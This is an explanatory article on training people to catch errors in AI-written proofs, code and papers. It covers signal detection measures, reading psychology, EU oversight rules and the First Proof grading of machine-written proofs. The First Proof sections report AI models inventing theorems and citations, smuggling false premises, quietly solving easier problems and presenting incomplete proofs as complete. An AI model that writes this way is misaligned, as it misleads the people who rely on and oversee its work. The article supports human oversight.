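# Training people to find errors in machine-generated proofs, code and papers

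## What does it mean to audit machine-generated work, and how is the skill measured?

Language models now write computer programs, mathematical proofs and research papers, and a person often has to read the result before anyone relies on it. Auditing a finished piece of technical work means reading it to decide whether it is correct and to locate any errors. Programmers call this code review, and journal editors call it refereeing. Researchers in mathematics education use the term proof validation for judging whether a purported proof establishes its theorem, as opposed to reading the proof to learn from it.

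Whether people can learn to audit better is an old question. Psychologists have studied proofreaders, software engineers have run experiments on code inspection, and the medical journal *BMJ* once tested whether training helped its reviewers catch mistakes that researchers had put into manuscripts. Nearly all of this work used material written by people. Machine-generated work is produced in much larger quantities, and many of its mistakes are fluent errors, which are hard to notice because the passages containing them are well formed and plausible. It is therefore unclear whether the older findings carry over.

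### Deciding, locating, explaining

Here is a three-line "proof" that if 6 divides n², then 6 divides n. The number 6 divides the product n × n. A number that divides a product divides one of the factors. Therefore 6 divides n.

An auditor has to decide whether the proof is valid, locate the faulty step and explain the fault. This proof fails at the middle line, which assumes that a number dividing a product must divide one of its factors. That is true of primes, but 6 is not prime, and it divides 2 × 3 without dividing 2 or 3. A reader can reach the right verdict without finding this fault, by rejecting the proof out of vague unease or because of a mistaken objection to the first line. A scorer who records only the verdict will give that reader full credit.

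The theorem is true, so someone who tests it by trying values of n will never find a counterexample or discover the flaw in the proof. But with 4 in place of 6, the same three lines "prove" something false, since 4 divides 2² but not 2. Auditing means checking the reasoning, whereas testing shows only how the work behaves on the cases somebody thought to try. The two overlap more with code, because a failed test often leads straight to the defect. Repair is a further skill. The fix here is to apply the rule to 2 and 3 separately, since both are prime, but a reader can spot the bad line without seeing that fix, or write a correct proof without noticing what was wrong with the old one.

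A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will fail. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that nothing forces a reviewer to understand an AI-generated change that has already passed its automated tests. The reviewer can approve it while wrongly believing that they understand it. Spinellis argues from general findings in psychology, such as people's tendency to overrate how well they can explain everyday mechanisms, and offers no measurements of code reviewers. Still, the argument is a good reason not to assume that people who have written code for years are good at checking it.

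### Why the checking matters for oversight of AI

A developer who approves an AI agent's code puts that code into service, and a referee who passes a machine-written proof lets other people build on the theorem. People's ratings of AI answers have wider effects than a review of one program, because developers use them for training. Raters compare answers, and developers then adjust the model towards the kind that raters preferred. If raters reward a fluent answer because they missed its error, training pushes the model towards more answers like it. A blind spot that raters share can therefore affect everything the next model writes.

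Checking also takes up a growing share of researchers' time. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. As some stages of research became easier, the bottleneck moved to physical experiments and validation. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of the respondents said their main bottleneck had shifted this way in the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs, and that 46% spend more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and three quarters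 a week for someone who saves seven hours.

These are self-reports from online panels, which may overrepresent heavy users of AI. Much of the downstream work is also laboratory work, which better reading would not speed up. Codreanu distinguishes a mathematical proof, which a checker can compare against formal rules, from a predicted protein function, which somebody has to test by building the protein in a lab and trying it in a living system. People can audit the proof and the written argument about the protein, but auditing can't settle whether the prediction is correct.

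Chat logs give a rough idea of how often scientists question AI output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, a check or a revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same task, they did so more often when the request called for more expertise. They may also have checked other answers outside the chat, for example on paper.

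*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight of an AI system into monitoring, where errors are detected, and intervening. To provide protection, a reviewer must both spot a defect and have the power to block the release. The paper divides monitoring into three requirements: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. Training can help with noticing and interpreting, but it can't supply missing information, such as a study's unreleased raw data.

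There is less agreement about who should do the monitoring. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper on co-design workshops, describes two kinds of overseer: domain experts, who know enough to judge whether an output is accurate, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Having oversight experts move between fields makes sense only if some of their skill is general, which is an empirical question.

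### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes training for overseers a legal duty, at least for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 26, organisations that deploy such a system must assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. Article 14 concerns how companies build and supply the system. The people who oversee it must be able to

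- understand its capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and to check it less because a machine produced it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system.

For remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their physical features, two competent and trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

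None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also softened a broader duty that covers all AI systems. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level.

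The Act's high-risk rules will also not cover most people who audit proofs, code and papers. A mathematician who referees a machine-written proof, for example, will rarely count legally as a high-risk overseer. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education and vocational training, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The Act does not apply to systems built solely for scientific research, according to one of its recitals, but a general-purpose system that a scientist happens to use does not get that exemption.

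Where the rules do apply, they leave open what counts as adequate training. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for making providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, even though a system's design and context of use both contribute to it, and argues that regulators will find awareness hard to enforce. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe regulators' choice between checklists, which are simple but possibly ineffective, and empirical tests of real overseers, which take a lot of resources. Recording on a checklist that someone attended a course doesn't show whether they now catch more errors, which has to be measured.

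### Counting hits and false alarms

In ordinary work nobody knows how many mistakes a document contains, so nobody can calculate what share of them a reader found. Experimenters therefore use planted errors, which are mistakes they add on purpose. The hit rate is the share of actual errors that the reader reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reader reports as faulty. An item can be a whole proof, a function in a program or a single line, and this choice affects the scores. Suppose a twenty-line proof has one faulty line. If the item is the proof, a reader who calls it faulty without knowing why scores a hit, but if the item is the line, a random guess has only a one-in-twenty chance of being right.

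Hit rates and false-alarm rates tend to rise together, because a reader can raise both just by objecting more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering in the 1950s, separates this readiness to object from skill. In the theory, each item gives the reader some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Flawed items give more on average than sound ones, but both vary, so the two ranges overlap. The reader reports an error whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The criterion is the position of that threshold, or how much evidence the reader wants before calling something an error. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well the reader tells faulty from sound work, whatever the threshold. In the standard version, where the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

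d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes about 0.25 and 10% becomes about −1.28. A reader with 60% hits and 10% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 1.53. A reader who cannot tell faulty from sound work has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of zero. The usual measure of the criterion, c, is minus half the sum of the two z values. It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the curves and positive when the reader is reluctant to object. The first reader's c is about 0.51.

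In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed the same framework for people who oversee AI, and called the readiness to report "response bias". They extended the framework from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which requires choosing a standard of fairness before counting hits. They argue for measuring oversight this way but don't report how well overseers do.

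### Skill and suspicion

Suppose this reader audits 1,000 items, and 5% of them contain an error. This share is called the prevalence. The reader finds 30 of the 50 flawed items and raises false alarms on 95 of the 950 sound ones.

Suppose someone now warns the reader that machine-generated work is full of mistakes. The reader learns nothing about what the mistakes look like, but starts objecting on weaker evidence. With d′ unchanged, a false-alarm rate of 25% corresponds to a hit rate of about 80%. The table compares this reader with one whose training improved their skill.

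| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Flaws found (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| More suspicious | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | 40 | 238 | 14% |
| More skilled | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 40 | 95 | 30% |

(The small difference in d′ between the first two rows comes from rounding the hit rate.)

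A training study that counts only hits cannot distinguish a reader who has become more suspicious from one who has become more skilled, since both could go from finding 30 flaws to finding 40. A reader who reports every item as faulty scores 100% on hits with no skill. A course that dwells on how unreliable machines are could easily shift the criterion, making readers more willing to report errors, without improving d′, their ability to tell faulty items from sound ones.

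More suspicion can still be the right policy. In the example, it catches 10 more flaws but raises about 142 more false alarms, or roughly 14 for each extra flaw. That trade is worthwhile if the code runs a pacemaker, but not if each false alarm takes up a colleague's afternoon and the flaw would have been a misaligned button. An organisation that wants this trade can instruct its reviewers to flag more, without a training programme.

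The share of correct verdicts is an even worse measure. A reader who accepts all 1,000 items is right 95% of the time but finds no errors, while the reader who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound items is right only 88.5% of the time.

Prevalence also affects how useful a given level of skill is in practice. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagines an AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them entirely correct, and says that he would not rely on it. He would have to read all 100, spending most of the effort on correct papers, and might still miss the flawed one. With these papers, the reader in the table, before training, would raise about ten false alarms a day, miss the flawed paper on four days out of ten, and be right in about 6% of their objections. In a laboratory test where half the items are flawed, 86% of the same reader's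 objections would be right. Their d′ is 1.53 in both cases, if the low rate of errors doesn't also change how they read. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore make a reader look far more dependable than they would be at work.

The measures also have practical limits. If a reader finds all five planted errors, the formula gives an infinite d′, so studies with few errors need a statistical correction and still produce only rough estimates. The formula also assumes bell curves of equal width. Experimenters can check this by asking readers for confidence ratings instead of a yes or no, which gives hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds. In a long paper or program, it's often unclear how many "sound items" there are, so some researchers just count the unfounded objections, which is still far better than ignoring them. The material may also contain real mistakes that nobody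 planted. A reader who reports one deserves credit, but a scorer who has only the list of planted errors will mark it as a false alarm.

### Measuring what training changes

Experimenters measure the gain from training by comparing trained and untrained readers on items that neither group has seen, because readers who meet the same faulty proof twice may remember the answer. Improvement on new items of the kind they practised is called near transfer, for example when someone trained on short number-theory proofs gets better at other short number-theory proofs. Improvement on a different kind of work, for example from code to proofs, is called far transfer. A test weeks or months later shows whether either kind lasts.

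Far transfer would be the more valuable result, since nobody can practise on every kind of work that machines produce. It is also where counting only hits is most misleading. Knowing that a certain type of loop often runs one step too far doesn't help someone check a proof, but suspicion can carry over to any kind of work. A programmer who leaves a course warier of machines may object more often to code, proofs and papers, and will then find more of the errors in all three. Without false-alarm rates, this would look like a general skill in auditing.

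## Why do readers overlook mistakes in text that reads well?

Training can raise a reader's d′ only by changing how that person reads. Fluent readers recognise common words at a glance, use context to anticipate what comes next, and settle for an interpretation that fits well enough. These habits make reading fast, but they also let mistakes through. Most of the research used short passages, student volunteers and errors such as misspellings, conditions very different from checking a flawed proof. A few experiments come closer because they used mistakes that read well.

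### Letters inside familiar words

Psychologists use a demonstration sentence that begins "Finished files are the result of years of scientific study". The full sentence contains six fs, but most people count only four or five, according to *The effect of prose context on visual search for letters* (Schindler, 1978). People are most likely to miss the three fs that appear in "of".

The psychologist Alice Healy measured a similar effect in 1976 by asking people to find every t in a 100-word passage. Schindler reports that the word "the" contained 28% of the ts but accounted for 62% of the ones that people missed. People were therefore about four times as likely to miss a t in "the" as a t elsewhere. Healy proposed that people process letters and whole words at the same time, and move on once they have recognised the word, even if they haven't finished processing its letters. Because they recognise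 common words fastest, they are most likely to miss letters in those words.

If that is right, making the words look strange should help. Schneider and Healy (1998), in *Detecting Phonemes and Letters in Text*, gave 50 students a 25-word passage in an ordinary or a script font and asked them to look for the letter t. With the ordinary font, the students missed 37% of the t's in "the" and 4% of those in other words. With the script font, they missed 16% and 2.5%.

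Koriat and Greenberg (1994) do not accept that familiarity is the main cause. In *The extraction of phrase structure during reading*, they argue that readers use words like "the" and "of" to work out the structure of a sentence, then stop attending to them as they turn to its meaning. The influential GO model, summarised in *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions*, combines the two ideas. In this model, readers recognise common words before their letters and hardly need to process words that the context makes predictable. On either account, overlooking letters is a side effect of competent reading, and Koriat and Greenberg note that the effect is larger in more skilled readers.

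Schindler also tested whether people can avoid the problem by trying. He told half of his 200 students to read ten short passages and circle a target letter, and the other half to ignore the meaning and search each word letter by letter. The second group missed just as many letters and did just as well on a surprise test of which words had appeared, so they had probably read the passages anyway. Either they disregarded the instruction or they couldn't follow it.

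These experiments are limited as evidence about errors, because a t in a correctly spelled "the" is not a mistake. In 1980 Healy instead gave people a proofreading task in which the misspellings swapped two adjacent letters, such as "elobw" for "elbow", as the software company Cedrus explains in *Proofreading Errors on the Word The*. People did better on "the" than on other words, according to Koriat, Greenberg and Goldshmid (1991). Swapping letters in such a short word changes its whole appearance, which stops the reader from recognising it and moving on. Familiarity can still hide a misspelling that looks enough like the intended word. Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, cite research in which people noticed "sleat" for "sleet" more often than "grean" for the more common word "green".

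An experienced programmer might similarly read a standard loop as a unit and miss that it starts at 1 instead of 0. The analogy is plausible, but the letter experiments don't test it.

### Text the reader already knows

Familiarity with a text can help people find errors in it, although writers often hear that they should get someone else to proofread their work because they know it too well. In *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy (1983) studied how knowing a passage affects people's ability to see visual errors when they reread it. In follow-up experiments, Levy and Begin (1984) found that people detected errors faster and more accurately in familiar texts. They concluded that these readers still analysed the words' appearance and meaning, but did so more efficiently, which left more attention for finding errors.

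Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, had people write texts and then proofread, and found support for the common intuition that one's own writing is harder to check than someone else's. A writer knows what a sentence was supposed to say and can easily read that instead of what is on the page. Writing a text also makes it feel more familiar than reading it does.

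These results don't contradict each other if the two kinds of familiarity work differently. Knowing what a passage says frees the reader's attention, while writers who remember what they meant to say mentally fill in the missing or correct word. This suggests auditing another person's proof by reading it once to follow the argument and again to check it.

It is less clear whether the user of an AI system is more like a reader or a writer. Someone who receives a finished program from a language model didn't choose its words, and so resembles Levy's readers. But someone who has specified every feature and asked for ten rounds of changes has firm expectations about what the program does, as a writer does about their own text. These experiments don't include anyone in that position.

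Rereading may make a misspelling easier to find but a false statement more believable. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) reviews research in which people were more likely to accept a statement as true if they had encountered it before. The contrast is a conjecture, because the findings on misspellings and on belief come from different tasks.

### False details and contradictions

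"How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", even though they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson documented it in 1981 by showing people questions on a computer, one at a time, for five seconds each, and checking that they knew the correct facts. According to Buttner (2002), people missed the error 52.3% of the time on average, though only four of the questions contained one. When Erickson and Mattson had people verify statements printed in a booklet instead, the figure fell to 26.5%, though the change from screen to booklet could explain some of the difference. An auditor's task is more like verifying a statement than answering a question, so the lower figure may be more relevant.

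According to Song and Schwarz, the best-supported explanation is that readers inspect a detail closely only after noticing a possible mismatch. When a question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah, many readers miss the error because both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God that had to do with water. If the question names Nixon instead, the illusion disappears. The hardest mistakes to notice are therefore near misses, such as a proof that applies a theorem about closed and bounded sets to a set that is only closed. The theorem exists, it belongs to the right area of mathematics, and most of its conditions hold.

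Warning people doesn't remove the illusion. In earlier studies, many participants missed distortions even when researchers had told them the text might contain some or had asked them to look for them. Song and Schwarz also warned their students, showing them an ill-formed question about President Gerald Ford and telling them to answer such questions with "can't say". Still, 15 of the 17 students who then read the Moses question in a clear font answered "two".

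Readers can also miss contradictions that take no outside knowledge to spot. In 1982 Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein found that people who missed a contradiction in a text often still rated their understanding of it as high. They called this the illusion of knowing. Readers who have formed a coherent general picture of a passage feel that they understand it, even if its sentences contradict each other. An auditor who approves a proof because "it all made sense" may be reporting only this feeling.

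People may not know how good they are at finding errors. *Metacognition and proofreading* (2016) observes that many people are highly confident of their ability. It found that older and younger adults proofread similarly well and judged their own performance similarly well. The older adults' extra decades of reading apparently gave them no advantage, although ageing could have cancelled one out.

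### Looking for a particular kind of error

People read differently when they know what kind of error to look for. Readers' eyes normally rest longer on rare words than on common ones. Kaakinen and Hyona (2010), in *Task Effects on Eye Movements During Reading*, compared proofreading with reading for comprehension in 37 people and found that this difference was larger in proofreading.

Schotter and colleagues tested whether proofreaders read everything more cautiously or adapt to the errors they expect. They recruited two groups of 48 people. Everyone first read sentences for comprehension and then proofread another 90 sentences, 30 of which contained an error. The first group's errors were non-words, such as "trcak" for "track". The second group's were real words in the wrong place, such as "trial" for "trail" in a sentence about runners training for a marathon behind a school. The researchers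 told each group which kind of error to expect.

The first group found 89% of the errors and the second found 81%. Both groups wrongly objected to only about 2 to 4% of the correct sentences. Average d′ was 3.05 for non-words and 2.53 for wrong words, so wrong words were harder to detect even though readers never had to look beyond a single sentence.

The eye movements were recorded on sentences without errors. In one of them, a gardener pulls up either "weeds", which readers expect, or "roses", which they don't. When reading for comprehension, both groups spent about 20 milliseconds longer on unexpected words than on expected ones. When proofreading, the group checking for non-words still spent only 17 milliseconds longer on the unexpected words, while the group checking for wrong words spent 75 milliseconds longer. That group's extra time came mainly from later processing, including rereading,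 and not from the first look at the word.

So only the people checking for wrong words, not those checking for non-words, paid more attention to whether each word suited its sentence. This is evidence that careful reading varies in kind as well as amount. It also suggests that checking for one kind of error does little to catch another. A reviewer who checks a program for badly named variables may spend a long time on it without considering whether the algorithm is right.

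However, the experiment's task was easier than most audits. The readers knew exactly what kind of error to expect, and a third of the sentences contained one. Errors in real work are often rarer, which may make them easier to miss.

### Errors that no single line reveals

Software finds many errors that are visible in a single word. A spellchecker will flag "trcak", and a compiler will usually reject a misspelled command. The errors left for a human auditor tend to be in lines that look correct by themselves.

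Suppose one file of a program calculates a delay in seconds and passes it to a function in another file that expects milliseconds. Both files are well written, and only someone who compares them will see the problem. A paper's methods section might describe 40 participants while a table reports that 34% of them recovered, which is impossible because 13 out of 40 is 32.5% and 14 is 35%. In the earlier proof about divisibility by 6, the faulty line is grammatical and resembles a true theorem about primes, and the reader needs outside knowledge to see that it is false.

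In most technical audits, the auditor is mainly looking for errors like these, so the proofreading experiments are a poor guide to how many errors an auditor will find. Their passages were often under 100 words, and a reader could find each target without turning a page. The Moses illusion and the illusion of knowing are better models because the reader has to compare a statement with something they already know or with another sentence. Even so, comparing two statements in a short text is much easier than comparing an assumption on page 3 with a step on page 17.

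The Moses experiments also leave out lack of knowledge, a common reason for missing technical errors. Erickson and Mattson checked that people knew about Noah, so the misses came from a failure to use that knowledge. In a real audit, someone who approves the proof about 6 might never have learned that the rule applies only to primes, or might know it and not think of it. A reader who never learned the rule needs to study some number theory, while one who didn't think of it might benefit from a routine such as writing down the conditions of every theorem the proof uses and checking them one at a time. A test that records only whether the reader found the error doesn't show which problem the reader had.

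### Does polish lower scrutiny?

Good writing may make readers check a text less carefully. The usual argument relies on processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to take in. Text that is easy to process feels familiar, familiar claims seem true, and people have less reason to examine a claim that already seems true.

Song and Schwarz review evidence for these steps. In one experiment, people were more likely to accept statements such as "Orsono is a city in Chile" when the colour contrast made them easier to read. In another, people believed the saying "woes unite foes" more readily than a version with the same meaning that didn't rhyme. But these people were judging isolated claims, often without any way of checking them, which is quite different from deliberately searching for errors.

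Song and Schwarz then tested the effect on error detection directly. They asked 32 students the Moses question in either a clear black font or a grey script font. With the clear font 88% answered "two", compared with 53% for the script font. In a second experiment they asked 60 students what had swallowed Joshua, although the biblical story is about Jonah. With the clear font 47% gave an answer such as "whale", compared with 23% for the script font.

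Each student also answered a question with no error in it, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives. The table combines the results of the two experiments.

| Response | Clear font (47 students) | Script font (45 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the distorted question as faulty | 17% | 40% |
| Answered "Switzerland" to the sound question | 72% | 51% |

The script font helped people notice the distortion, but it also made them worse at answering the Swiss question, which had nothing wrong with it. Nobody called that question faulty, so the font didn't cause false alarms in the strict sense. Instead, it made people less willing to trust the first answer that came to mind, which is useful only when that answer is wrong. A 1996 paper on the Moses illusion from Lynne Reder's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University is subtitled "Response bias not sensitivity",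 which also suggests that people can become more willing to object without getting better at telling distorted questions from sound ones.

This is evidence that ease of reading can reduce error detection, but it is limited, because each student saw only one distorted question and the groups were small. More importantly, changing only the font makes for a clean experiment, but people who worry about polished machine-generated text usually mean its confident tone, correct terminology and orderly structure. Some of those features help the auditor. A clearly organised proof is easier to check than a muddled one, and Levy and Begin's explanation of their results implies that anything that makes reading easier could leave more attention for finding mistakes.

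Making text harder to read can also backfire. In another experiment by Schneider and Healy, an unusual font reduced how often people missed the t in "to" from 50% to 21%. But it increased how often they missed the o from 4% to 21%, because it distorted the letter's normally simple shape. It is plausible that polish lowers scrutiny of a brief question with one wrong detail. Extending that claim to long technical documents is an inference, and the benefits of clear writing may well outweigh any loss of scrutiny there.

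### Can practice improve proofreading?

None of the experiments described here trained people to proofread and then tested them on new text some time later. Schotter and colleagues gave feedback after every sentence, but only to keep people on task, and they didn't report whether anyone improved. Levy and Begin studied a kind of transfer, but it came from knowing the passage, so their results aren't evidence about near transfer to an unfamiliar passage.

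Reading aloud is the closest thing to a teachable improvement. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) describes an experiment with texts that each contained one to five grammatical or word-choice errors, of a kind that an ordinary spelling and grammar checker would be less likely to find. People who read aloud did far better than those who read silently or in a font designed to be difficult, which suggests that difficulty alone isn't enough to make people careful. Reading aloud makes people produce every word, including the small ones that silent readers pass over. There is less reason to expect it to reveal a missing assumption in a proof, since finding one may require comparing one page with another.

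## How do mistakes in machine-generated work differ from human mistakes?

People's writing often shows where they are unsure of an argument. The notation gets clumsy, a phrase like "it should follow that" appears, or a detailed argument shrinks to a single sentence where the author got stuck. Referees who notice these signs know where to read more carefully. The signs appear because the person who struggled with the mathematics also wrote the sentences. A language model can write a false step as smoothly as a true one, so a checker who relies on such signs may find fewer of them, or find them at steps that are correct.

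### The First Proof experiment

The best evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems whose solutions they have found but not yet published. In February 2026 the organisers posted ten problems and gave anyone a week to attempt them. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs and about six of Google DeepMind's appeared to be correct.

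The proofs were hard to judge. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told the magazine that this was a main lesson of the round, and that the models made some mistakes that nobody who understood the words would make. The models overstated published results or made a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

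The organisers didn't grade that batch, but they graded the next one (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They ran four systems on ten new problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses, programs that call a public model many times and combine the results. One harness was missing an answer because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions. Thirty mathematicians refereed them in June 2026, with two or three reading each solution. The referees knew the systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and Harvard FAS reports that the people running the tests didn't know which system was which either.

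Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Revisions were minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated below "minor revisions", however badly it was written. The editors then combined the reports into one decision per solution.

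| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The first two grades count as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. The headline result looked better, since seven of the ten problems were passed by at least one system. ProofCouncil passed six and failed to get a pass on another because of the technical fault, which is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system six or seven out of ten.

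### From seven in ten to three in sixteen

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, later used the same reports to build a benchmark for automatic proof checkers. It contains 13 flawed proofs and only 3 correct ones. They left out one system because its proofs contained so many errors. They needed proofs with a clear verdict, so from the remaining systems they kept only those that every referee considered essentially flawless or that every referee thought needed major revisions.

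The editors' decisions show which solutions the benchmark left out. Judging by its record, the excluded system must be Momus. The three better systems produced the other 29 solutions, of which 5 were flawless, 11 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions and 10 were rejected. The last two groups total 13, the number of flawed proofs in the benchmark, so those proofs are all the failures of the three systems. The benchmark's 3 correct proofs are the flawless ones on which the referees were unanimous. It left out the 11 solutions that had passed with minor revisions.

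So the two scores don't conflict, but the selection matters to anyone who wants to train people on these proofs, because it removes the borderline cases and raises the share of flawed proofs from 45% to 81%.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a third, still higher score for the same problems, with passes on all ten, one of them for a partial result. An AI verifier decided whether a proof was complete, which the researchers note is different from expert validation.

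### Did the referees find the same errors?

The referees agreed closely on verdicts. None of them would have accepted any of the 13 failed solutions in the benchmark with minor changes.

It is harder to say how often the referees named the same error, because the editors' summaries give examples rather than a rate. On a geometry problem, all three referees noticed that ChatGPT had invented the theorem on which its proof depended. On a problem about von Neumann algebras (algebras of operators used in quantum theory), two referees asked for major revisions to a ProofCouncil solution but stressed different things. One estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite the proof, while the other pointed to a missing ingredient in a definition and to unjustified computations. A referee of another proof came close to raising a false alarm by calling a step unclear when it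 followed immediately from a textbook formula.

Barkallah and colleagues used a language model to merge the overlapping complaints into 24 distinct errors, a little under two per flawed proof. This list is probably incomplete, though they treat it as complete, because a referee who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to look for another, and the list omits any errors that every referee missed. The referees also met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions, so they probably agreed more than people working alone would have. The reports are a good source of real errors with known locations, but they can't show what share of errors an expert finds.

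### Which signs of trouble remain

The quality of the writing was a poor guide to correctness for the referees. On a problem about matroids, which are abstract structures that generalise linear independence, ChatGPT's answer was clear until the crucial step. There it gave a vague paragraph about standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works, and the referees rejected the answer. On a topology problem, one referee thought UCLA's solution was the most poorly written of the four. It used "admissible" throughout without defining it, but the mathematics was correct.

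The level of detail was misleading too. A human author usually explains the hard part at length and skips what every reader knows. In these proofs, the referees repeatedly found routine steps spelled out meticulously and the hardest ones glossed over. One solution even included an explanation that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. A checker who takes detail in the easy steps as a sign of care in the hard ones will therefore trust these proofs too much. A checker could instead work out where the difficulty of the problem lies and read that part of the proof first.

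At least five of the rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, although one of these was then written as if the proof were complete. None of ChatGPT's four rejected solutions appears to have included such a statement, which may be because OpenAI's prompt told the model not to return until it had a complete proof. For the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers introduced negative scores for wrong answers, and Anthropic's entry left some problems unanswered. Whether a model expresses doubt thus depends partly on its instructions and how it is scored, so a confident tone in one setting is little guide to its tone in another.

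The most instructive failure is ChatGPT's answer to a problem about whether a randomly fluctuating system can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The model cited a theorem as if its conclusion held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty, yet the solution labelled its use of the theorem the "key point". The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error, which is a near miss like the one in the Moses question.

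### Kinds of error in machine-written proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the failures that First Proof's problem-setters described after the first batch into four kinds:

- **Citation fabrication.** The model invents a paper or a lemma. On one topology problem, several runs cited lemmas that don't exist.
- **Premise smuggling.** The model states a substantial claim as background knowledge, without proof or source. On a problem from quantum field theory, it introduced the very claim that the question was probing, which is false, as "a fundamental result".
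- **Silent reformulation.** The model solves an easier problem than the one it was given.
- **Local-to-global gaps.** Each step works in its own small region, but the proof never establishes that the pieces fit together.

They then examined eight proofs that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the problems, and all eight were wrong or inadequate. An automatic search matched 16 of the proofs' 22 citations to real papers and was inconclusive about the other six, so it did not confirm that any were fabricated. But every proof relied on at least one smuggled premise. A tool that looked for phrases such as "well known" and "standard argument" caught the problem in only four of the eight. In the others, the model had, for example, applied a real theorem outside the conditions under which it holds, without using any of the phrases the tool looked for.

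Eight proofs from a mid-range model can't show how common each kind of mistake is. Stronger models did invent things in the second batch. ChatGPT attributed the made-up geometry theorem to a numbered proposition in a real paper by the problem's author, and Momus made up a definition and supported it with a paper that predates the concept. Opening the cited source makes these errors obvious, but it doesn't reveal a misapplied theorem, because the source exists and contains the theorem.

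Human mathematicians also misapply theorems, but any comparison is indirect because First Proof's referees did not grade human attempts alongside the machines'. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors later announced a mistake. In one, the author overlooked one of the two equations that define a set, much like ignoring one of a theorem's conditions.

Errors in published mathematics are also common. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports on a search for counterexamples in 656 papers posted online before August 2026. About 30% had an error that was simple to repair, 6% had one that affected a central claim, and another 28% had only a literal gap where the intention was clear. Invented sources and excessive care over easy steps are therefore probably more distinctive of machine proofs than misapplied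 theorems.

### Defects in AI-written code

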